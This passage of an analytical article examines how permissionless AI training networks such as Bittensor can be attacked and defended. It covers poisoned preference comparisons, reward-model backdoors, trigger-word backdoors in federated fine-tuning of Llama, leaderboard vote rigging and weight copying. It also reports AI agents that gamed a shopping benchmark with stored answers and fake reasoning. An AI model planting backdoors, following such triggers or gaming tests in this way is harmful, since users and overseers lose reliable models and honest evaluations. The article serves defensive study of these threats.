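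Noise-tolerant versions of DPO build the same kind of correction into the training loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce. A corrected estimate is still less precise than one from error-free comparisons. In this example, the network would need about two-thirds more comparisons to estimate A's share as precisely as it could without the errors.

Collecting more ratings only reinforces a bias that most raters share, such as the preference for long answers that Sapien found in its labellers. A model trained on these ratings would look much like Wang and colleagues' poisoned model, even if every rater was honest. Nothing in the data shows that the preference is mistaken, so the network needs outside evidence to detect the error.

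Targeted false feedback is concentrated in a small part of the dataset. Suppose a network has 100,000 comparisons, of which 800 involve a certain company, and an attacker supplies 500 of those 800. Of the 300 honest comparisons, 70% favor the accurate answer, A, giving it 210 votes. The attacker always votes against A, so it gets only 26.3% of the 800 votes, even though just 0.5% of the whole dataset is false. If the network put that correct 0.5% rate into the formula, it would adjust A's share from 26.3% to 26.0%, slightly further from the 70% among honest votes.

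*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) notes that earlier robust methods for fixed datasets were mostly designed for random noise. It proposes versions of DPO that withstand a limited number of reversed labels, including deliberate ones. An open network would have difficulty choosing that limit because it doesn't know how many raters are lying.

Assigning comparisons at random is a cheaper protection against the attacker in this example, who could influence 500 of the 800 comparisons about the company only by choosing what to rate. With random assignment, someone who supplied 0.5% of the network's comparisons would on average get four of those 800. Rando and Tramèr similarly suggest having one person write a prompt and another rate the answers. But random assignment also prevents a network from sending medical questions to doctors.

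### Filtering and trusted comparisons

A network can also try to find and delete false comparisons. Pathmanathan and colleagues tried several filters that had worked on image classifiers. Two of the filters looked for examples that stood out in the model's internal activity or in how they changed its weights, but neither separated false comparisons from honest ones. Removing the 10% of comparisons that the model fit worst also left most of the false ones in place.

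Removing the 10% of comparisons that were easiest to fit caught about 60% of the carefully selected poison, but much less of the randomly selected poison. At the same rates, a filter applied to 100,000 comparisons, 500 of them false, would delete 300 false comparisons and 9,700 honest ones. The 200 false comparisons left would be close to the 212 that corrupted Rando and Tramèr's reward model, though they would be in a larger dataset.

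Deleting honest comparisons can itself do harm. When Wang and colleagues dropped the 5% of comparisons with the highest loss, the share of prompts on which the poisoned model wrote longer answers fell from 73% to 65%, but its share of harmful answers rose from 9.9% to 12.0%. For an unpoisoned model, that share was 7.4%.

*SAFER* (2025) takes a more precise approach. It identifies features inside a reward model, which are patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable ideas, and uses them to find bad comparisons. *SAFER* also shows that an attacker can use the same information to choose which few comparisons to change, so a network that publishes its reward model helps both attackers and defenders.

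The network can test a reward model against trusted comparisons, made by people it knows and kept apart from the crowd's. Measuring overall accuracy reveals very little, as Rando and Tramèr's results show, but testing each topic separately works better. Suppose a reward model that normally agrees with experts on 70% of comparisons agrees on only 30% for one company. Twenty trusted comparisons about that company would be enough to distinguish the two rates with less than a 5% chance of error either way. But covering 1,000 topics would take 20,000 comparisons, which at $1 each would cost $20,000, twice what the network would pay for 100,000 ordinary comparisons at $0.10 each. These tests would still miss a secret word, because nobody would know to test for it.

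Training the reward model entirely on trusted comparisons is safer. Baumgärtner and colleagues used a clean reward model to choose among answers from language models that had learned to promote a target. The reward model rarely picked slanted answers unless most of the answers were already slanted. In tests by Sanderson and colleagues, a round of DPO on honest comparisons largely removed a backdoor planted during supervised fine-tuning, and a poisoned reward model couldn't restore it afterwards.

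Replacing Rando and Tramèr's dataset with 42,537 expert comparisons at $1 each would cost about $42,500, and the crowd would no longer decide what the model should prefer. Baumgärtner and colleagues suggest a cheaper alternative, getting the reward model's data and the example answers from different sources. But in a permissionless network, the same party may own accounts in both groups of contributors.

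### What 500 false comparisons cost

Suppose a network buys 100,000 comparisons at $0.10 each. An attacker supplying 0.5% of them has to submit 500, and earns $50 if they pass the checks. Supplying 5%, the share that changed Rando and Tramèr's finished model, takes 5,000 comparisons and earns $500.

A network can make it harder to change a model with false feedback by limiting how many comparisons it accepts from each verified party, meaning a person or group it has good reason to count only once.

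| Limit per verified party | Parties needed for 500 false comparisons | Parties needed for 5,000 | Fewest contributors who can supply all 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 500 | 1 | 10 | 200 |
| 100 | 5 | 50 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 25 | 250 | 5,000 |
| 5 | 100 | 1,000 | 20,000 |

With a limit of 20, the attacker needs 25 verified identities. At the alleged $30 price of a World credential, they would cost $750, or $700 after the network's payments. The attack on the finished model would need 250 identities and cost $7,000 after payments. That cost would deter someone who attacks for fun, but not a company that expects to profit when a popular chatbot recommends its product. If the limit applies only to accounts, the attacker can open 25 accounts and pay just the entry fees.

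These figures depend on thresholds that could easily be wrong. If the number of false comparisons matters rather than their share, 212 might be enough to corrupt the reward model, and 11 parties could submit that many at a limit of 20 each. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) shows that an attacker can often get the same reward model by reversing fewer labels. A careful network would therefore set its limit well below what the published experiments seem to require.

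The limit also applies to honest people. With a limit of 20 comparisons per person, a careful rater who would have done 2,000 has to stop after earning $2. The network also has to find and verify at least 5,000 contributors. If verification costs $2 per person, it adds $10,000, as much as the comparisons themselves.

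## Scoring the work when the scorers are also paid

Bittensor doesn't check who its validators are. It gives each one influence in proportion to its stake and pays it according to how closely its scores match the others'. Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus*, which describes the procedure of that name, explains that a simple majority vote isn't enough because dishonest scoring is hard to detect when the work is generated text or images. A validator who favours its own miners looks much like one with unusual taste, whereas a false report about whether a network stored a file stands out because anyone can check it.

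### From scores to payments

Each validator tests the miners and divides a total score of 1 among them. At the end of a scoring round, which normally lasts about 72 minutes, the blockchain works out the payments:

1. For each miner, it finds a benchmark, the highest score supported by validators with at least half the stake. A validator supports every score up to the one it gave.
2. It cuts scores above the benchmark down to the benchmark and leaves lower scores alone. Bittensor calls this clipping.
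3. It multiplies each clipped score by the validator's stake, adds up the results for each miner, and pays miners in proportion to their totals.
4. It pays validators for having backed the miners that earn well. A validator's claim on a miner, called a bond, depends on its stake and its clipped score. Bonds build up gradually, with each new round typically counting for 10%.

According to Bittensor, a subnet's miners collectively get 41% of its payments, its validators collectively get another 41%, and its owner gets the remaining 18%.

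Suppose Dana, Eli and Finn run the only validators on a subnet with two miners, X and Y. Dana has 30% of the stake and scores X at 0.6, Eli has 25% and scores it at 0.5, and Finn has 45% and scores it at 0.9. Each validator's scores add up to 1, so Y gets 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1.

Only Finn supports 0.9 for X, and 45% of the stake isn't enough. Dana and Finn together hold 75% and both support 0.6, so the chain cuts Finn's 0.9 to 0.6. For Y, the benchmark is 0.4, which cuts Eli's 0.5 to 0.4. The totals are

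X: 0.30 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.575

Y: 0.30 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.265

X therefore gets 68.5% of the miners' pay, only slightly less than the 71% it would have got without clipping. Clipping made little difference because Finn also gave Y only 0.1, and the chain doesn't raise low scores. If Finn had given both miners their benchmark scores, Y would have received 41% of the pay instead of 31.5%. So a validator with a minority of the stake can still reduce the pay of a favoured miner's rivals by giving them low scores, even though it can't lift the favoured miner's own score above the benchmark.

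Disagreeing does reduce Finn's pay. If everyone keeps giving the same scores until the bonds settle, and the subnet uses the default penalty, a validator's pay is proportional to its stake multiplied by the sum of its clipped scores. That sum is 1 for Dana, 0.9 for Eli and 0.7 for Finn.

Now let Finn hold 55% of the stake, with 25% for Dana and 20% for Eli.

| | Finn holds 45% | Finn holds 55% |
|---|---|---|
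| Benchmark for X | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Benchmark for Y | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| X's share of miners' pay | 68.5% | 88.2% |
| Dana's share of validators' pay | 35.7% | 20.7% |
| Eli's share of validators' pay | 26.8% | 14.2% |
| Finn's share of validators' pay | 37.5% | 65.1% |

Finn's scores are now the benchmarks, so the chain penalises Dana and Eli for rating Y higher than Finn did. It would do the same whether Finn secretly owned X or was the only one who had tested the miners properly, because it has no information about the work except the scores.

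### Gaining a majority from a minority

If Finn does own X, 45% of the stake may be enough to start with. Finn then gets 37.5% of the validators' pay and 68.5% of the miners' pay, or 53% of the two combined. By staking all of this pay, Finn can slowly move from 45% towards a majority.

Bittensor has simulated this kind of attack on networks of 512 accounts, 64 of them validators. A coalition of dishonest validators gave its own miners whatever scores suited it, while honest validators held 60% of the stake. To keep that 60%, the honest side's miners had to do at least 60% of the useful work when validators on the same side gave nearly identical scores. That minimum rose to 67% when the scores varied moderately and 73% when they varied more. Variation on Bittensor is normally between those last two levels.

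The paper concludes that when opinions vary widely, a party with 40% of the stake can eventually gain a majority if its miners do at least 30% of the useful work. Wider disagreement makes favouritism easier to hide, so the protection against it is weakest for judgments that can't be checked, which need it most.

Changing the one-half threshold doesn't help. In simulations with a 60% threshold, honest validators with less than 60% of the stake had no protection, even if their miners did all the useful work. A lower threshold lets smaller coalitions set the benchmark. According to Bittensor's *kappa*, a document named after the threshold's symbol, only the network's central governance can change the threshold, not subnet owners.

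### Why copying pays

Eli tested both miners, reported an honest opinion and earned 26.8% of the validators' pay. Eli would have earned 28.9% by submitting the benchmarks, 0.6 and 0.4, without testing anything.

*Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), from Opentensor, the foundation behind the network, shows that this holds generally for a single round, under some simplifying assumptions. A score below the benchmark earns less than it could, and any amount above it earns nothing extra. No validator knows the new benchmarks in advance, but the old ones are public and are a good guess if the miners haven't changed much.

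Many large validators realized that copying other validators' scores paid better than testing the work themselves. Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem*, updated in August 2026, explains that copiers used to earn more per staked token than any honest validator could, because validators who judge independently will sometimes differ from the benchmark. High returns also attract token holders who are choosing a validator to back, so a copier can gain influence as well as money. In the worst case, a few validators do all the testing and the rest repeat their results, so a score backed by 90% of the stake may represent one party's opinion.

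This is the old weakness of paying for agreement, which peer prediction tries to fix. Bittensor has the added problem of publishing the answers.

Opentensor tried to make copying less profitable because it can't identify copiers reliably enough to ban them. It points out that an honest validator with a slow connection may always report a little later than the others and look like a copy of them. Two validators' scores may also each resemble the other's earlier scores.

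### Sealed scores

Its method is called commit-reveal. In the original version, a validator first publishes a hash of its scores, a short code that matches only those scores and can't be reversed to recover them. Later it publishes the scores, and the chain checks them against the code. The validator adds a random number before hashing, because otherwise the same scores would always produce the same code, and a copier could recognise a code from an earlier round.

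While the new scores are sealed, a copier can use only old ones. If the best miner has since fallen behind, the copied ranking will be far from the new benchmark, and the copier will lose money.

Opentensor tested the idea on the recorded scores and stakes of 30 subnets over about two days in May 2024. It added an imaginary validator with 5% of the stake that always submitted the latest benchmarks it could see. The table gives the shortest delay at which this copier's return per token fell below the median validator's.

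| Delay needed | Number of subnets |
|---|---|
| 1.2 hours | 5 |
| 3.6 to 8.4 hours | 6 |
| 10.8 to 15.6 hours | 7 |
| 22.8 hours | 2 |
| No tested delay was enough | 10 |

The copier's return fell below the median validator's on 20 subnets, but copying remained worthwhile on all 30. A copier's alternative is to stop validating and delegate its tokens to an honest validator, who by default keeps 18% of the earnings, so copying is worthwhile until its return falls to 82% of the median. On five subnets, even a long delay left the copier with about 95% of the median. Liu, Yu and Steeves report in *Solving the Free-Rider Problem in Bittensor* that, in the same simulation, a delay of up to 18 hours lowered the copier's relative return by 0% to 11%, depending on the subnet.

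The simulation also found that copying tended to pay better where validators' scores were further from the benchmark. A copier gains most when honest people disagree, as they do about tact or style. Opentensor proposed commit-reveal for work whose quality becomes clear later, such as weather forecasts, and recommended peer prediction for images and text summaries.

Long delays also harm newcomers. A good new miner waits longer for its first scores to count and may be removed before they do, so Opentensor advised subnet owners to protect new accounts from removal for longer. On most subnets, delays of more than about six hours brought little further benefit.

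Sealing the scores doesn't stop validators from sharing them privately. To deter collusion, Opentensor suggested adding occasional tests with known answers and penalizing failure more heavily when the tests are rarer. The same arithmetic applies to audited raters, and both methods need someone trustworthy to supply the answers. Opentensor left this for future work.

Opentensor's *Amplifying the Weight-copying Penalty in Bittensor* (2024) develops a second penalty, called liquid alpha. It changes how quickly validators build up bonds with different miners, so that validators who recognise an improving miner early earn more than those who follow. In a small simulation where one miner suddenly improved a lot, liquid alpha cut the copier's pay by about a quarter at one point. When the miner improved only slightly, the cut was 6%, and after eight rounds liquid alpha was helping the copier. On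 recorded data from eight subnets, it shortened the delay needed by two to eight rounds, but Opentensor left out the subnets where neither method was enough.

### What runs today

According to Bittensor's *commit_reveal_weights_enabled*, new subnets now have commit-reveal on by default, though the owner can turn it off. Validators can encrypt their scores so that the chain opens them automatically at a set time. The delay shown is one round, or about 72 minutes, and owners can choose up to 100 rounds, or five days.

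In the 2024 simulation, 72 minutes was enough on only five of the 30 subnets. Those results are too old to show how many copiers make money now, but they give no reason to think that one round is generally enough. Bittensor warns that nothing can prevent copying if the ranking of miners hardly changes, because old scores stay accurate. It advises subnet owners to design tasks that keep miners improving. That may suit a contest between trading programs, but a subnet will reward copying for as long as the same miner reliably stays the best.

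TAO Daily's *Bittensor’s Spec 401 Upgrade Removes Friction for New Subnet Builders* reports that newly registered subnets now start with Yuma3, a later version of the consensus procedure. Yuma3 calculates bonds differently, so the validators' pay in the example above describes the older version, but the benchmark and the clipping work as before. Arbos (2026), in *The V431 Upgrade*, adds that since July nobody can keep sealed scores from opening by stalling the source of randomness that commit-reveal relies on.

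### How few wallets hold the stake

All of this assumes that honest validators hold most of the stake, so it matters how many parties it takes to form a majority. Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, analysed daily records of 121,567 wallets on all 64 subnets active between March 2023 and February 2025. On the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake. On more than half the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets could together form a majority.

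The 90% figure overstates the problem somewhat because it includes miners, who don't need much stake to do their work. It must also include many accounts that had come and gone, since some subnets in the data had more than 10,000 wallets and a subnet has only 256 places by default. Among validators alone, the richest 1% held a median of 66% of the stake, which is still high.

A large validator may hold tokens for thousands of delegators, but it alone decides which scores to submit. One party may also run several large validators, so there could be fewer independent scorers than wallets.

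Lui and Sun also looked at whether better miners earned more. The correlation between miners' performance scores and their rewards was only about 0.10 to 0.30, where 1 means the two rise together perfectly and 0 means no such relationship. The correlation between validators' stake and their rewards was 0.80 to 0.95.

The second result is expected in a system that pays validators in proportion to stake. The first doesn't show that good work goes unpaid, even though it looks worse. It measures performance by trust, which Bittensor defines as the fraction of a miner's stake-weighted score that remains after clipping. In the example where Finn has 45% of the stake, X keeps 81% of its score and Y keeps 91%. Y therefore counts as the better "performer", even though it gets less than half as much pay as X, no validator preferred it to X, and one strongly preferred X. A miner can have perfect trust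 even if every validator considers it almost worthless, because they all agree.

Miners' own stake also correlated with their rewards, with coefficients of 0.50 to 0.80. Lui and Sun read this as stake driving earnings, but the payment formula doesn't use a miner's stake. Miners who earn a lot of tokens may simply keep them staked.

One proposal to make a takeover harder is to count each wallet's stake only up to that of the wallet at the 88th percentile. On past data, controlling a majority of the counted stake would then have required about 20% of wallets instead of 1% to 2%. This assumes that large holders wouldn't split their tokens among more wallets.

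Both researchers work for FLock.io, another decentralised AI project, which gives them a commercial reason to find fault with Bittensor. The underlying records are public, so others can check the calculations. A greater limitation is that the data stop on 12 February 2025, the day before Bittensor changed how it divides money among subnets. The 64 largest validators used to decide each subnet's share. Arbos reports that the share now follows the average market price of the subnet's own token, with an adjustment for subnets that destroy part of their miners' pay. People who trade those tokens therefore have more say over which kinds of work get funded, and they may know even less than validators about the quality of that work.

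### When the validators agree on a bad test

Validators can follow every rule, agree with one another and still reward cheats. In *How We Stop Miners From Abusing Our Incentive Mechanism*, Schilbe describes a Bittensor subnet meant to produce AI agents that could shop online. Miners submitted agents, and validators scored them on a public set of shopping problems, such as finding a product that met certain conditions.

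Within weeks, agents that didn't shop dominated the leaderboard. They recognised the problems and returned stored answers, scoring over 90%. Some gave only the word "Processing." as their reasoning. When the operators began to search submissions for stored answers, miners disguised the answers.

Yuma Consensus could not help, because the agents had given the right answers to those problems and the validators had scored them correctly. Clipping penalises a validator for rating a miner higher than the other validators do, and here they were all running the same faulty test.

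The operators then split the contest in two. Agents now qualify on the public problems and compete in a daily race on new ones that nobody has seen. The agent with the highest score in the race wins the reward. A separate AI model reviews each agent's steps and lowers the score if the reasoning looks empty or fake.

Schilbe reports that in the first three races, agents that did well on the public problems also did well on the hidden ones, and that the operators caught and removed some cheats during the races. This is the subnet's own account, with no figures for how many cheats it caught or missed. Testing on hidden problems is still sensible, because a stored answer is useless for a new problem. The AI reviewer is less reassuring, because miners had already tried planting words in their prompts to influence results, and a plausible explanation is easier to fake than a correct purchase.

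The hidden problems also bring back a trusted party, because somebody has to write new ones for every race and keep them secret until it starts. Schilbe acknowledges that validators can collude with miners and that a problem becomes public once the network has used it. If the person who writes the problems sells them in advance, the scores will again be accurate but meaningless.

Hidden prompts would also stop miners from submitting stored answers on a subnet that rewarded the kindest reply. But validators would have to judge the replies themselves, and miners could learn to please them with length or flattery.

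### Rigging a public leaderboard

Public leaderboards show what happens when voting is free and requires no stake. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site ranks the models from these votes using the Bradley-Terry formula, which reward models also use.

Hiding the models' names is meant to stop people from voting for a favourite. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), researchers could tell more than 95% of the time whether a particular model had written an answer, from little more than the words it contained. They then simulated an attacker who voted only when the chosen model seemed to be one of the two being compared. It took 696 votes to move the second-ranked model to first place and 3,127 to move the fifth-ranked model there.

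The chosen model rarely appears, so the attacker would have had to enter more prompts than votes, about 45,000 in the first case and 206,000 in the second. A daily limit on each visitor would make that very tedious for one person, but less so for someone with thousands of accounts.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found a way for an attacker to use almost every vote to raise a chosen model's rank, even votes between two other models. In a Bradley-Terry ranking, a model gets more credit for beating a strong opponent than a weak one. A vote between two other models changes how strong they appear, and so changes the score of every model that has faced them. In simulations based on about 1.7 million real votes for 129 models, only hundreds of new votes could raise a model's rank. In one example, a small Microsoft model rose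 15 places within about 27,000 votes.

Random assignment limits a rater who wants to lie about one company, but it is a much weaker defence here because the attacker can use whatever pair comes up. A network that pays miners according to this type of ranking would have the same weakness.

Both teams ran their attacks on copies of the data, and Chatbot Arena told the first team that it knew of no real attempt to manipulate the ranking. The site already had bot protection, limits on how fast people could vote and a system to detect suspicious users, and it was adding logins and CAPTCHAs. The first study explicitly concerns a site without such defences, and a permissionless network would have to do without most of them.

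### Letting token holders settle the facts

When users of Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, dispute an outcome, holders of a separate token called UMA vote on it, with votes weighted by the tokens they have staked. As on Bittensor, they seal their votes and reveal them later. Voters in the minority lose a little of their stake. In March 2025, Polymarket faced complaints about the power of one large token holder.

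In one Polymarket market, people traded about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. UMA voters settled it as "yes", although the two countries hadn't concluded a deal and didn't sign one until 30 April. Traders accused a single holder of casting about a quarter of the votes through three accounts. Polymarket conceded that the result wasn't what its users had expected but refused to give refunds.

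Even if the accusation is true, a quarter of the votes isn't a majority, so other holders must have voted "yes" too. Some may have read the market's terms differently. But anyone who expected "yes" to win had a financial reason to vote for it, whatever they believed. Sealed votes prevent people from copying a large holder's vote, but they can still guess what that holder wants.

The rigged leaderboards concerned matters of opinion, but anyone could have checked whether the two governments had reached an agreement by reading the news. Polymarket's rules still settled the question by vote, and the voters could also have been betting on the result.

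## Accepting model updates from strangers

A bad model update has a more direct effect than a false comparison, because it goes straight into the model's weights.

The basic procedure for combining updates comes from federated learning, in which many parties train one model without pooling their data. Google, for example, uses it to predict the next word on its Gboard phone keyboard, and what people type stays on their phones. Training runs in rounds:

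1. A server sends the current model to some of the participants.
2. Each participant trains the model on its own data and sends back an update.
3. The server averages the updates and changes the model accordingly.

### Averages, medians and Krum

Averaging participants' updates is safe only if everyone is honest. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) that a single participant can set the average to any value. Suppose five honest participants want to change one weight by 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and a sixth wants the average to be 3. Six values with an average of 3 add up to 18, and the honest ones add up to 5, so the sixth participant sends 13.

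Now suppose the five honest participants are joined by two accounts that both send −10. The average is

(0.8 + 0.9 + 1.0 + 1.1 + 1.2 − 10 − 10) / 7 = −2.14

so the weight moves in the wrong direction. The median, the middle value when all seven are in order, is 0.9, which is close to the honest average of 1.0.

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analyses two rules that treat each weight separately in this way. One takes the median. The other, the trimmed mean, drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Dropping two values from each end leaves 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, which average 0.9. Dropping only one from each end leaves in a −10, and the average falls to −1.24. The trimmed mean therefore requires an upper limit on the number of bad participants, which is unknown in an open network.

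Blanchard and colleagues' own rule, Krum, compares whole updates. If there are n updates and up to f may be false, Krum finds the n − f − 2 nearest neighbours of each update and adds up the squared distances to them. It keeps only the update with the smallest total. In the example, n is 7 and f is 2, so Krum uses three neighbours for each value. The total for 1.0 is 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.06. The total for −10 is about 235, because only one other account sent anything similar. The values 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 tie for the lowest total, and Krum breaks the tie by account number.

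Yin and colleagues tested their rules on a model that reads handwritten digits. They divided the data among ten machines and gave one of them reversed labels, so that 0 became 9, 1 became 8 and so on. Accuracy fell from 94.3% to 77.3% with plain averaging, but only to 87.4% with the median and 90.7% with the trimmed mean.

They also proved a limit on what any such rule can do. If a share α of m machines is bad and each machine has n examples, then for a standard class of problems the error can't be smaller than roughly

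α / √n + 1 / √(n × m)

Adding machines shrinks only the second term. With 100 examples per machine and a tenth of the machines bad, the first term stays at 0.01 however many machines there are, while going from 100 machines to 10,000 cuts the second term from 0.01 to 0.001. As with Yupp's ratings, recruiting more people doesn't reduce the error caused by dishonest ones if their share stays the same.

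### Where these rules fail

The table shows the same five honest values with different false ones. Each rule expects two false values.

| Rule | Two accounts send −10 | Two accounts send 0.8 | Six accounts send −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | −2.14 | 0.94 | −5.00 |
| Median | 0.9 | 0.9 | −10 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.9 | 0.9 | −5.33 |
| Krum | 0.9, 1.0 or 1.1 | 0.8 | −10 |

In the third column, the false values stay inside the honest range, so nothing looks wrong, but they still pull the median and the trimmed mean down to 0.9. Krum does worse than the plain average because it selects the value closest to its neighbours, and the three false values are identical.

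A shift of 0.1 in one weight is harmless, but small shifts in many weights can add up over repeated rounds. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) found that when 20% of participants were attackers making such shifts, they cut an image classifier's accuracy by 50% despite the defences. They could also plant backdoors without hurting accuracy. The attackers could estimate the range of honest updates well enough from their own data, so they didn't need to see anyone else's.

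Large models make the problem worse. Even an honest update has unusual values for some of its weights, so a rule that rejected any update with an unusual value would reject every update. *A Little Is Enough* also points out that a large change to one weight hardly affects the total distance that Krum measures. According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022), the worst-case error of the median and the trimmed mean can grow with the square root of the number of weights, so a model with 100 times as many weights could have ten times the error.

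Honest people may also disagree because their data differ. Suppose five contributors train on English text and want to leave a weight at 0, while two train on Swahili and want to raise it by 1. The average is 0.29, but the median is 0, so the Swahili updates don't change the weight. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) reports an image-recognition test with 1,000 participants whose data differed. Accuracy was 86.6% with plain averaging, 84.2% with the median and only 46.9% with Krum.

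Multi-Krum, which averages several of the updates that Krum would choose, scored 86.2% in the same test. People have long preferred it in practice, but nobody had proved that it withstands false updates until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues did so in *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026).

The last column of the table shows what happens when false accounts outnumber honest ones. Krum's proof requires the total number of accounts to be greater than 2f + 2, where f is the number of false ones, so with five honest accounts it holds for at most two false ones. All these rules are based on the number of accounts, and one party may own several.

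### Backdoors, and how realistic they are

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, studied participants who manipulate the update itself instead of just the data used to compute it. Their main example was a next-word prediction model trained by 80,000 participants. Eight malicious participants could make it complete certain sentences with their chosen word half the time. Attackers who could only falsify their training data needed 400 participants for the same effect.

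In some tests, one malicious update in one round was enough to make the backdoor work every time, without reducing the model's accuracy on its ordinary task. Krum made the attack stronger. Federated learning often encrypts updates to protect people's privacy, so the server sees only their sum and can't check individual updates for anything suspicious.

Other researchers doubted that such attacks would work in practice. A paper called "Can you really backdoor federated learning?" drew a reply subtitled "Yes, you really can", and *SoK* (2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences, cites both.

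Shejwalkar and colleagues, half of whom worked at Google, object that published attacks often assume that a quarter of the participants are malicious. For the Gboard keyboard, which has about a billion installations, an attacker would need to control about 250 million phones. When they tested much smaller shares, the accuracy of a model that reads handwritten characters fell from 83.4% to 81.4% when 0.1% of participants trained on false data, and to 73.4% when only 0.01% manipulated their updates. But with simple defences, such as limiting the size of each update, accuracy usually fell by less than one percentage point even when 1% of participants were malicious.

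These results are reassuring for Gboard, but much less so for an open network. Covenant-72B combined at most 20 updates in a round, so a single account could supply 5% of them. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider manipulated updates unlikely when the participants are a few dozen banks or hospitals, because contracts bind them and professionals maintain their software. An open network may have as few participants without either safeguard. The study also tested only attacks that make a model less accurate, not backdoors.

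*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) notes that later honest training can gradually overwrite a backdoor planted by a lone attacker. In *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training*, Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2026) tested this effect on a small image classifier with 100 simulated trainers, half of them malicious, who took turns in random order. After 10,000 steps, honest training alone had barely helped, and the backdoor still worked 99.5% of the time.

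Auditing a random tenth of the steps cut this to 7.2% and added less than 3% to the running time. Each audit had a 90% chance of catching a malicious step, and a trainer who was caught became less likely to get another turn. The result depends on attackers not knowing when training will end. If they know, they can wait to attack until no honest training is left to overwrite the backdoor, and a network that publishes its training schedule reveals this. A trainer who can return under a new name also escapes the penalty for being caught.

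### When each contributor holds part of the model

Most of this evidence comes from small models. *FedGraph* (October 2026) still described backdoors in federated fine-tuning of language models as underexplored.

The largest language models also don't fit on an ordinary machine. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* describes a system that Macrocosmos, a company that develops for Bittensor, designed to replace Subnet 9's winner-takes-all contest. IOTA gives each miner a few of the model's layers. The miner receives results from the preceding layers, runs its own layers on them and passes the output on. A central program, the orchestrator, assigns the layers and determines when miners should combine their work.

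Validators secretly choose a miner, rerun part of its work and compare the results. The miner earns a fixed amount for each training pass it completes correctly. This fixed payment removes the incentive to hoard models, but miners can't try better training methods because validators must be able to reproduce their work.

Miners with the same layers periodically average their weights. IOTA divides the weights into slices and assigns each slice to a different pair of miners, who each calculate its average. If their answers differ, at least one of them is wrong. Fifty miners form 1,225 pairs, so there are 1,225 slices. If ten of the miners fail, only the 45 slices whose miners both failed are lost, and 96% survive.

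The paper argues that this also prevents collusion, because miners know only their own assignments. But someone who runs ten of the fifty miners knows the assignments of all ten and controls both answers for the same 45 slices. Matching answers also show only that the miners averaged correctly. If one set of weights is poisoned, two honest miners will both include it in their averages and their answers will still match.

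Macrocosmos has proposed another check, CLASP. It sends training examples through randomly chosen miners and looks for miners whose examples tend to have a high loss, meaning the model predicts them badly. The only test was a simulation with 25 miners, which assumed a malicious miner raises the loss by 10%. Macrocosmos left CLASP out of the first release.

An attack may not noticeably raise the loss. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) split a billion-weight version of Llama 3.2 into four parts and fine-tuned it on conversations about finance. One malicious participant held the second part and couldn't see the prompts or the answers. The finished model complied with 94% of harmful requests that contained a trigger word, compared with about 20% without the attack. The loss on held-out finance conversations hardly changed, so a check like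 CLASP would have had little to detect. After further safety training, the backdoor still worked more than 60% of the time.

*SENTINEL* (2026) reports that the usual robust averaging rules fail when contributors hold different parts of a model, because one participant's errors spread to everyone further along. Its own detector scored above 90% on F1, which combines the share of attackers caught with the share of accusations that are correct. But the benchmark attacks it introduces aim to disrupt training, so these results don't show that the detector would catch a participant who wants the model to train well but with one hidden behaviour.

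### How Gauntlet scores an update

*Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) introduces Gauntlet, a system running on Bittensor that tests whether each update improves the model. It is designed for contributors who each hold a full copy of the model. They can choose their own hardware and settings, and can train on extra data.

Validators first run quick checks on many contributors. They check that each update arrived on time and in the right format, and they use a few sample weights to check that the contributor was working from a recent copy of the model. Each failure cuts part of the contributor's score by a quarter, so four in a row reduce that part to 32% of its starting value.

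The main test is slower. A validator measures the model's loss on a random batch of text, applies the update and measures the loss again:

score = loss before the update − loss after the update

If the loss falls from 2.500 to 2.497, the score is 0.003. The validator applies the update at reduced strength because a single contributor's update is noisier than the average of many.

Scores like these fluctuate from round to round, and in the first run the validators could test only five contributors per round. Gauntlet therefore uses the scores only to rank the contributors tested together. It feeds the rankings into OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games, which builds a rating for each contributor over many rounds.

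A contributor could still copy somebody else's good update. To discourage this, Gauntlet assigns each contributor some text to train on, then compares how much the update helps on that text and on random text. Someone who trained on the assigned text should usually do better on it. Gauntlet keeps a running result for each contributor:

new result = γ × old result + (1 − γ) × (+1 if the update helps more on the assigned text, −1 if it helps less)

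If γ is 0.9, a contributor who starts at zero and passes ten times in a row reaches a score of 0.65. A copier passes about half the time, so its score stays near zero. Gauntlet multiplies this score by the OpenSkill rating, so a copier earns very little even for an excellent update.

The comparison works best against someone who copies a stranger's update at the last minute. It is weaker evidence that two accounts are independent, because someone who owns both knows both assignments.

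Gauntlet then selects the contributors with the highest scores, scales their updates to the same size, and averages them. The scaling prevents anyone from dominating the average by sending enormous numbers. In the first run, Gauntlet also moved every weight by the same amount, using the combined update only to determine whether each weight went up or down. These steps limit how much damage one update can do in a round, but an update of normal size can still be harmful.

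### Why payments are squared

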